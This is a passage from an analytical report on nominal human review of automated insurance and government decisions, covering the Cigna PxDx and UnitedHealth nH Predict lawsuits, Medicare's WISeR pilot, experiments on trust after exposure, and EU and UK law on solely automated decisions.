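2. Software compares the codes with a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepts for that procedure. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
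3. If they do not match, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director in a batch.
4. The medical director signs the whole batch electronically without opening the patients' files, and Cigna refuses to pay.

Cigna disputes the last step. Part of the evidence for it comes from a former Cigna doctor, who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 claims took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, a former executive whose team built the system, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that." His account carries some weight because he was defending the system, which he believed had saved billions of dollars and blocked unnecessary care.

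According to the company documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The table shows how much doctors' time 300,000 refusals would take at different speeds, assuming each doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per refusal | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (the former doctor's estimate) | 17 hours | 0.05 |
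| 1.2 seconds (the average in the documents) | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 hours | 63 |

Four minutes is an assumption. A doctor could open a file and check the main facts in that time, but a difficult case could take much longer. With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed very few claims carefully. If they had spent all 100 hours on ten-minute reviews, they would have reached 600 claims, or one in 500.

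The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Spending four minutes on each would have taken her about 8,000 hours.

Muney acknowledged that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said that processing an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screened and a medical director reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore saved money by paying for a cheap test without review.

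Cigna's handling of a test of the autonomic nervous system shows how PxDx changed that calculation. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for the test. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If an ordinary refusal cost $200 to process, refusing these claims without PxDx would have cost more than it saved.

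Without a quick signature, Cigna would realistically often have paid claims like these, since a full review would have cost more than it saved. The medical director's signature let Cigna refuse small bills that it had previously found too expensive to dispute.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes a much more limited system:

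- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Most ultrasounds, for example, do not go through it.
- Cigna uses it after treatment, so a refusal affects who pays and does not stop the patient from getting care.
- Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that PxDx checks. Its PxDx refusals amount to less than 1 percent of all its claims.
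- The treating doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim, discuss it with a medical director, or appeal. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim.
- The savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans Cigna manages, and medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

Cigna says the software only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's position that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

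Cigna's percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 refusals were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months, and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. The quick payments benefited patients and their doctors, but they don't show how carefully medical directors looked at the remaining claims.

Cigna gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their cases. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said that medical directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". It did not mention the patient's medical records. The two sides may therefore agree that doctors usually did not open patients' files, but disagree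 about whether checking the codes against the policy counts as a review.

If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes arguably takes little medical judgment, and software may do it more reliably than a tired doctor. Cigna says that Medicare also refuses claims without an accepted diagnosis code. ProPublica counters that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for having the wrong codes, not on medical grounds. If the comparison is merely clerical, the medical director's signature adds nothing. Yet Cigna gave van Terheyden a medical reason for the refusal and put a doctor's name on it.

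His appeal also shows that a closer review does not guarantee a better decision. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he had needed the test to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000 unless the treating doctor resubmitted the claim. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. That success rate is concerning, but it probably overstates how often the refusals were wrong,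 because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. According to Healthcare Finance News, Cigna responded that it could not confirm PxDx had affected the original plaintiffs. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, or those of two of the other five plaintiffs. He relied on a statement from a Cigna medical officer, which the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict.

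For the remaining plaintiffs, Judge Drozd had to decide whether Cigna would have broken the law if their allegations were true. They alleged that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors used the system. Drozd rejected the argument, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

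He therefore let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and another based on a California law about who may deny care on medical grounds.

The judge interpreted the promise but did not find that Cigna had broken it. The parties still dispute whether medical directors only pushed a button. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using the PxDx process "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". Cigna counts the medical director's approval as part of that process, so this does not concede that the software decides. Cigna also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that checks codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the label matters little because the plan promised that a doctor would decide.

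Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Because a promise that a doctor will decide does not guarantee approval, the plaintiffs could win an order changing how Cigna reviews claims without proving that it owed them benefits.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed October 29 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which would let them represent everyone in a similar position. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

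### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. The lawsuit against the company concerns care after a serious illness or injury, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar earlier patients.

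If UnitedHealth refuses to cover more days in a facility, the patient has to pay or leave. PxDx refusals came after treatment and usually involved a few hundred dollars, so a poor review in a UnitedHealth case could do much more harm.

The plaintiffs include the estates of members who have died. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they make several allegations:

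- UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended.
- It threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's criteria.
- It knew the tool was inaccurate, because appeals reversed more than 90 percent of its refusals.
- When a patient won an appeal, it promptly issued another refusal.

No court has found any of this to be true. The 90 percent figure has the same weakness as the PxDx appeals figure, since it covers only refusals that someone challenged.

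The court recorded in February 2025 that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. A year later, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) described several uses of the tool but denied that it refuses care. The company's earlier denial may have been narrower than the court's summary of it.

The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through treatment and can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a plan covers a stay, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

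Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home. They also use it to help decide when to review whether a stay is still medically necessary, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators remain responsible for the schedule.

Even if a doctor makes every refusal after a careful review, the tool could still affect the result by influencing when that review happens. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a woman with a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing facility. Her coordinator schedules a review for day 14 and refers the case to a medical director, who ends coverage. Had the estimate been 25 days, the coordinator might not have reviewed her case until the following week, and UnitedHealth would have paid for the extra days. UnitedHealth has not admitted that this happens, and an early review can also end in an approval.

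The staff numbers do not show how thorough the reviews are. If each of the 122 medical directors spent 1,500 hours a year on reviews, together they would have 183,000 hours, enough to spend half an hour on each of 366,000 cases. UnitedHealth did not say how many cases the directors decide, and naviHealth also works for other insurers.

### The promise as a contract term

The plaintiffs' case survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, based on whether the care is appropriate and covered. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair competition. To decide those five, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's refusals, or its way of making them, were reasonable, and federal Medicare rules already govern those subjects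 and displace state law.

The judge let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. For these, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota needed only to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had said it would do. The court therefore relied on the promise of human review and treated it as a contract term that members can sue over. It did not decide whether UnitedHealth broke that term, or how much a person must do to "make" a decision.

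UnitedHealth's documents do not clearly promise that a doctor will make each refusal, because "Clinical Services Staff" could include nurses and therapists. The company says only doctors refuse care, which would go beyond what it promised. The ruling also gives insurers a reason to promise less, because a plan that said only that the insurer "will decide whether your care is covered" would have given these plaintiffs much less to sue over.

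Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from a rule that Medicare members must finish a four-level appeals process before suing. None of the plaintiffs had finished it. He accepted for the purpose of the ruling that UnitedHealth issued new refusals after members won appeals and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, which would make it almost impossible for anyone to finish.

The plaintiffs have since won access to evidence about the tool. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care, which could show whether they felt free to disagree with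 the tool. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code.

Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage, but she cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but naviHealth also took over the review work that year, so its staff or policies could have caused the rise, as well as the software.

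If the plaintiffs win, they will also have to show what the broken promise cost them. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes calculating how much members overpaid for their plans, which would put a price on the promise of human review. That price may be hard to establish, since in the British visa experiment a much larger human role changed people's choices by only about 4 percentage points. People choosing a health plan may care far more about having a doctor decide, but the plaintiffs would need evidence of this.

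*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

CMS promised that in WISeR, its pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, a licensed clinician, "not a machine", would make any recommendation against coverage. This is more specific than UnitedHealth's wording because it requires a licence and expressly rules out a decision by software. A clinician who merely pressed a button would not satisfy it if a court read it the way Judge Drozd read Cigna's plans.

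Patients in traditional Medicare may have more trouble enforcing the promise of human review than UnitedHealth's members, who could sue over their contracts with a private insurer. Medicare patients have no such contract with the companies that run WISeR, so they depend mainly on CMS to hold those companies to the program's rules, and on their own right to appeal. CMS's supervision is especially important because the companies earn a share of the savings, whereas Cigna says that its savings go to its clients.

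The best early evidence is CMS's letters to its contractors, which are mostly complaints about late or faulty paperwork rather than findings that a machine refused anyone's care. Even the backlog of 459 cases in New Jersey does not prove a shortage of clinicians. At 20 minutes each, the cases would take 153 hours to review, about a week's work for four people. Too few clinicians may have been available, or clinicians may have decided the cases and nobody had sent the decision letters.

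ProPublica learned from Cigna's records how many claims were refused and the average time spent on each. Without similar figures for WISeR, nobody outside the program can tell whether its clinicians are reading the files.

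## What exposure does to trust and legitimacy

When a reporter or a court reveals that a promised human review was nominal, people learn that the review was poor and that the organization described it falsely. If the organization had said openly that software made the decisions, people could have blamed it for the software's mistakes but not for a false description. Exposure could therefore do more damage than open automation. It could make people doubt the organization's honesty, anger those who thought a person had considered their case, and spread distrust to other agencies. The evidence for all of this is indirect.

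### Error and dishonesty

A wrong decision mainly gives people reason to doubt an organization's competence, but a false account of how the decision was made also gives them reason to doubt its honesty, and therefore everything else it tells the public. In the holiday-rental experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, people's ratings of a decision-maker's ability and integrity each predicted how fair they thought the process was. People who learn that a human review was only nominal have a reason to lower both ratings.

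How far trust should fall depends on how often honest organizations end up with nominal review. Suppose a claimant believes that 80 of every 100 agencies are honest, and that review has become nominal at 10 percent of the honest agencies and 80 percent of the dishonest ones. Nominal review would then be found at 8 honest agencies and 16 dishonest ones. If she learns that her own agency's review is nominal, her estimate of the chance that it is honest should fall from 80 percent to 33 percent. If she instead believes that staff cuts and growing workloads have made review nominal at 40 percent of honest agencies, her estimate should fall only to 67 percent.

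The reason for the gap therefore matters. A press officer who repeats an outdated sentence has made a mistake, while the Robodebt official who misled the Ombudsman did so intentionally. But a claimant reading about a nominal review usually can't tell whether the false assurance was a mistake or intentional.

An agency caught misdescribing its human reviewers could also lose credibility on matters that people care about more than human review. Accuracy mattered far more than the human share of the decision in the British visa experiment, and applicants who know about the misdescription have less reason to believe the agency's accuracy figures.

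### Being heard without effect

People tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a say in it. Researchers who study procedural justice, or what makes a process seem fair, have also found that having a say can backfire when it turns out to have had no influence. They call this the frustration effect.

Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, observed something similar in a game played for money. It paired a manager, who started with 2 points, with a worker, who started with 12. Each point was worth $1.50. At the end, the worker could transfer points to the manager, who received two for every point transferred. One of five rules determined how much a transfer cost the worker. Before any transfer, both players chose the rule they preferred. The manager could then pay a small fee to learn the worker's choice, and could follow or ignore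 it.

| What the manager did | Share of managers | Average transfer, with the top row set at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the worker and followed the answer | 22.5% | 100 |
| Did not ask | 53% | 72 |
| Asked the worker and ignored the answer | 24.5% | 54 |

Workers whose managers asked for their opinion and then ignored it gave a quarter less than workers whose managers never asked. The manager imposed a rule in both cases, so the difference suggests that workers resented being asked and then ignored. Managers who ignored the answer mostly explained that their own rule was better.

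The managers chose whether to ask and whether to listen, so the groups may have differed from the start. A worker who proposed a selfish rule was perhaps more likely to be ignored, and would probably have given little anyway. The researchers could partly adjust for this, because the rule a worker picked gave some indication of how generous that worker was.

In a Belgian experiment reported in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) randomly assigned 3,102 people to read different accounts of a government making transport policy. In some versions, the government convened a panel of randomly selected citizens, then adopted all, some or none of its recommendations. In others, it decided without a panel. Compared with having no panel, support for the decision-makers, the process and the policy tended to be higher when the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations,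 and was lower when it adopted none.

The Belgian participants only read about the panel, so people may react badly when a government ignores a consultation they took no part in. Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that the public judges from the government's response whether it was sincere in asking. If so, the frustration effect comes partly from doubts about the government's honesty, and the two kinds of damage overlap.

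The effect appeared when people had been asked for their opinion and could see that it made no difference. Many nominal reviews do not meet those conditions. Cigna's patients did not address the medical director before she signed their refusals, so learning about the signatures would show them that a promise had been broken, but not that they had been heard and ignored. The effect is more likely for a claimant who spent an afternoon collecting documents for a caseworker and later learned that the caseworker could not change the result.

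Even then, the claimant's position differs from the workers' because the managers in the game could have followed the advice but chose not to, whereas a nominal reviewer may have wanted to help but lacked the power. Claimants might feel less anger at that reviewer and more at the agency.

### Distrust that spreads

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants in total, on whether one system's failure changes what people expect of another. In a typical study, participants read a news story about a government error. Half read that an algorithm had made it and half that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make mistakes elsewhere.

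In one study, a nationally representative US sample read that a British benefits system had miscalculated payments and pushed people into debt. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the chance that Social Security payments in Arkansas would be miscalculated. The average rating was 4.81 when an algorithm had made the British errors and another algorithm would calculate the Arkansas payments, and 4.30 when people did both. The gap was about the same among technology experts who read about a different case.

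Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how similar people think algorithms are. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, so one algorithm's failure seemed more informative about the next. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that the systems had little in common, the gap nearly disappeared.

The spread of distrust could keep people from getting help. In one study, some parents read about an algorithm's mistakes and then considered applying for a family benefit calculated by another algorithm. Others read about a person's mistakes and considered applying for a benefit calculated by another person. The first group was less willing to apply, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In another study, about software meant to prevent child abuse, participants rated their trust in a police department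 in another state at 2.52 if algorithms were involved and 4.02 if people were.

These gaps in willingness and trust probably overstate how far distrust spread from one agency to the other. The second agency also used an algorithm in one version and a person in the other, so participants who disliked automation would have rated it lower even without reading about a failure. Participants' expectations of mistakes accounted statistically for only about a quarter of the gap in trust and 30 percent of the gap in parents' willingness to apply. None of the studies included a group that read about no failure, so they show that distrust spreads further from algorithms than from people, but not how much a failure reduces trust.

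The studies also did not describe a failure of human review. People could blame such a failure on either the software or the reviewer. Their distrust may extend to other automated systems if they conclude that a machine had been deciding all along, but it may stop with one doctor if they think that doctor was careless. An organization that blames its reviewer, as Detroit's police chief did after the false facial recognition match, may therefore protect its software's reputation as well as its managers.

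### Reading about a rubber stamp

The closest experiment to an exposed nominal review comes from Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, recruited to resemble the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three texts, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions:

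- Officials or judges do the work, slowly or inconsistently.
- AI does much of it, faster and more consistently.
- The same AI text, plus a paragraph on dependency: the government has lost the staff or skills to manage without AI.
- The same AI text, plus a paragraph on contestability: people can hardly challenge the AI's decisions.
- The same AI text, plus a paragraph on assessability: nobody can tell how the AI decides.

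After each text, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that they and the country were losing control over important decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or judges | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.72 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and weak contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
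| AI with benefits and weak assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by about 0.36 standard deviations but also raised the sense of lost control by 0.25. When any of the risks was added, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Between 66 and 71 percent of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

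Part of the gain in trust comes from how the comparison was set up. The text about officials emphasized delays and mistakes, while the first AI text mentioned only advantages. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", just after the tax and welfare texts had described AI as quick.

Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success", meaning that efficiency makes AI popular at first and wider use then reveals the risks. Their experiment shows that people react badly when they read about the risks. It doesn't show that support will rise and later collapse, because different groups read the different versions and the study didn't follow anyone's opinion over time.

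Two of the contestability texts describe nominal review almost exactly. In the tax version, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment but has become "a mere rubber stamp" after staff cuts. In the welfare version, supervisors approve most of the AI's decisions without meaningful review.

Compared with the text about officials, the tax version lowered trust by 0.57 points. The welfare version lowered it by 0.20, which could be due to chance. Trust was already lowest for welfare, at 2.97, so perhaps participants expected little from that system. The drop was larger, at 0.98 points for tax and 0.87 for welfare, compared with the text that described the same AI and its benefits without the extra paragraph.

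Those drops still do not measure the effect of a broken promise, because participants never read a promise of human review before learning that the review was nominal. The paragraphs also combined nominal review with staff cuts, obstructed appeals and uncorrected mistakes, any of which could lower trust. No version described a government that openly let AI decide without human approval but kept a good appeals process. Without that comparison, the results cannot show whether nominal review is worse than open automation.

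### Separating the broken promise from the harm

Real scandals have the opposite weakness. They provoke real anger, but its cause is hard to isolate. A Robodebt recipient might distrust the government because it demanded money she didn't owe, because no official had checked the figures, or because officials defended the scheme for years. A survey that found less trust after the scandal would combine the effects of all three.

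Timing makes before-and-after comparisons even harder. Criticism of Robodebt was public by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, so the scheme has no single date of exposure. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was also changing how people felt about their government. Opinions of US health insurers reflect premiums, bills and refused treatments as well as how doctors review claims.

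Even a clear fall in trust after the Australian and Dutch welfare scandals would mostly reflect reactions to wrongful debts and accusations, because a false promise of human review was not central to either scandal. The Australian government had removed a check that its internal guidelines required, and Dutch caseworkers did examine the applications the computer selected.

Cigna's PxDx system offers a better opportunity to separate the effect of a missing review from the effect of a wrong refusal. Most of the bills were small, and some refusals were presumably correct under the patient's plan. Suppose a patient's plan did not cover a $200 test, and he later learns that a doctor spent about a second on the refusal. He was never entitled to the money, so he missed out only on the review. Researchers could compare his trust in Cigna with another patient's trust in an insurer that had promised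 only an automatic check and correctly refused the claim. Repeating the comparison for patients whose claims were wrongly refused would show how much the harm adds to the loss of trust.

### If few people notice

Exposure may also matter less than the experiments suggest, because most people may never hear of it. Robodebt sent debt notices to 526,000 people, or roughly one Australian in 50. By mid-2021, 42,000 Dutch parents had come forward, about one resident in 400. Everyone else could learn about the schemes only from the news or someone they knew.

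In the British experiment, participants had to stay on a text for at least 30 seconds and answered questions about it straight afterwards. Participants in the studies by Longoni and colleagues also gave their opinions immediately after the story. Someone who scrolls past a headline about insurance claims pays less attention and has weeks to forget it. None of these results shows whether the loss of trust lasts until a person next applies for a benefit or chooses an insurer.

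People who already distrust an organization may also learn little from the exposure. A claimant who always assumed that nobody read her file may not feel betrayed when the promise of human review proves false. In the British experiment, average trust in government was below the middle of the scale even for the version without AI.

If exposure is rare, a false promise of human review could increase trust on average. Suppose an organization loses three times as much trust when the promise is exposed as it gains when it isn't. The promise then increases trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in four. This helps explain why an organization that cares only about its reputation might keep making a promise it has stopped honouring. The calculation leaves out the people who received bad decisions that nobody checked, and a regulator would have to count them.

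Exposure can harm an organization even when the public pays little attention, because courts, legislators and regulators read documents that most people never see. The Dutch cabinet fell after a parliamentary inquiry, and a few determined patients are enough to pursue the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth. An organization can therefore lose its legal or political authority to run a system even if general trust hardly changes.

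### Promising human review again

Organizations often respond to exposure by repeating the promise of human review or making a bigger one. Cigna responded to ProPublica by insisting that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim. The Australian government responded to the Robodebt inquiry by speaking of a larger role for humans.

One study by Longoni and colleagues suggests why this is tempting. All 304 participants read about errors in disability benefits in Michigan, then rated how likely errors were in Ohio.

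| What failed in Michigan | Who would decide in Ohio | Expected errors in Ohio (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Another algorithm | 5.39 |
| A person | Another person | 4.60 |
| An algorithm | A person, assisted by an algorithm | 4.30 |

Giving a person the final decision removed the extra distrust that the algorithm's failure had caused. Longoni and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies emphasize human oversight to keep distrust from spreading.

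The result does not show that the remedy works after a nominal review, because the algorithm that failed in Michigan had no human overseer. Participants had no reason to doubt that the person in Ohio would do the job, whereas people who have just read that doctors signed refusals in bulk have reason to doubt the next promise of review by a doctor. The recommendation also depends on the oversight being real, since participants only read a sentence about it and could not see anyone checking a claim.

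Repeating the promise without adding reviewers risks a second exposure. For the claimant who thought that 10 percent of honest agencies and 80 percent of dishonest ones had nominal review, the first exposure lowered her estimate of the chance that her agency was honest to 33 percent. If the agency promised to fix the problem and she judged a second failure by the same percentages, her estimate would fall to about 6 percent. An agency that has lost credibility would do better to publish something outsiders can check, such as its reviewers' hours and caseloads.

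### An experiment on disclosure

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to learn that a promised human review was nominal, and it is unclear whether any experiment has. In a direct test, participants could apply for a small bonus by explaining why they qualify under a set of rules. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups and later show each group an audit of how the decisions had really been made.

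| Group | What participants read before applying | What the audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Open automation | Software decides alone | Software decided alone |
| Open thin review | A person approves the software's decisions within seconds | A person approved them within seconds |
| Promise kept | A person studies every application and decides | A person studied every application |
| Promise broken | A person studies every application and decides | A person approved the software's decisions within seconds |

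All four audits would report the same error rate, so participants could not blame the thin review for worse results. Comparing the broken promise with open automation would show whether exposure does more damage than openly saying that software makes the decisions. Comparing it with open thin review would isolate the effect of the false description, since the review is the same in both cases.

To separate the effect of the broken promise from that of the harm, the researchers would give half of each group a correct decision and half a wrong one, and pay the wrongly refused bonuses at the end. They could also vary the explanation for the broken promise, telling some participants that managers knew the statement was false and others that a rising workload had overwhelmed the reviewers. If trust fell much further in the first case, dishonesty would account for most of the loss.

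The researchers should measure trust, acceptance and perceived legitimacy separately, along with trust in an unrelated agency to see whether the distrust spreads. They should also offer participants another round of applications and record who takes part, because applying again takes more effort than answering a survey question. Asking the same questions a month later would show how much people forget.

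The study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. If 30 percent dropped out before the second survey, it would have to recruit about 1,440 people in total. Testing whether a broken promise does more harm when the decision is also wrong would take roughly four times as many people, only about a third more than took part in the Belgian and British experiments combined.

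## How the law tells real review from token review

An organization that offers only nominal review can lose the public's trust, and in some places it can also break the law. European courts and regulators have developed tests of whether a person really took part in a decision, and lawmakers in Britain, Canada and the United States have written their own. Most of these tests require a reviewer who can change the result. They differ on what the reviewer must read and understand, and on what happens if the review falls short.

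In an invented case, a doctor at a health insurer checks requests that software proposes to refuse, including one for a knee operation. Her screen shows the software's score of 87 out of 100, which indicates that the operation is probably unnecessary, but it gives no reasons. She has 20 seconds to decide, too little time to read the patient's records, which are one click away. She has formal authority to approve the operation, but she confirms the refusal.

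### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Article 22 does not define "solely". On the narrowest reading, the doctor's click would take the knee refusal outside the article. European regulators rejected that reading in their 2018 guidance. They wrote that an organization cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply the software's results without real influence on them. Under the guidance, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider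 all the relevant data.

The doctor has the authority and presumably the medical competence, but she considered only a score, so under the guidance the insurer's decision would almost certainly count as solely automated. The lack of reasons for the score matters less, because in the regulators' example of sufficient involvement, a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account. If the doctor had 20 minutes and read the records, she could probably meet this standard without knowing how the software calculated the 87.

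### Two rulings on who really decides

The guidance does not bind judges, but two rulings in 2023 also looked past the formal role of the human.

One case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant wanted SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

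The ruling makes a score's influence on the decision a question of fact. If an outside vendor had calculated the score of 87 and the insurer's doctors nearly always followed such scores, the vendor might be making decisions under Article 22. But the court did not say how heavy the reliance must be. Careful reviewers would also follow an accurate score most of the time, so it is unclear whether a lender whose review is meaningful could still count as drawing strongly on the score.

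In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that people had made the decisions to deactivate certain drivers' accounts. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for possible fraud, and the company said that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. The appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

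Uber told both courts that people had made the decisions, but only the second court required evidence for this. If the knee patient sued before judges who took the first court's approach, the insurer could probably win by describing its procedure. Under the second court's approach, the insurer would have to show what the doctor knew and did.

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated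 driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. The authority found the decisions fully automated, so the fine does not settle how much human review would have been enough.

### Britain's right of challenge

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with provisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute an idea that the EU has only in guidance and case law. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The doctor relied on profiling alone, and that counts heavily against the insurer.

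Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. According to Inside Privacy, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organization may usually let software make a significant decision alone, but as safeguards it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

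Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data about health. Without the patient's explicit consent, the insurer could make the decision this way only if it met a test of substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. The same 20-second review could therefore be lawful for a phone contract, if the company offered the safeguards, but unlawful for a knee operation.

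For ordinary data, the new rules weaken the incentive to add a token reviewer before the decision, but they make the review afterwards more important. Under earlier ICO guidance, the person doing this later review must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, and must be able to change the decision. The review is needed only when an applicant asks for it. If a company refused 10,000 applications and 5 percent of the applicants asked for a person, it would have 500 cases to review. At 20 minutes each, that is about 167 hours, a twentieth of the time needed to review every refusal, so the company could review those 500 properly. The other 9,500 applicants would get no human review, and some of them may have had good cases without knowing it.

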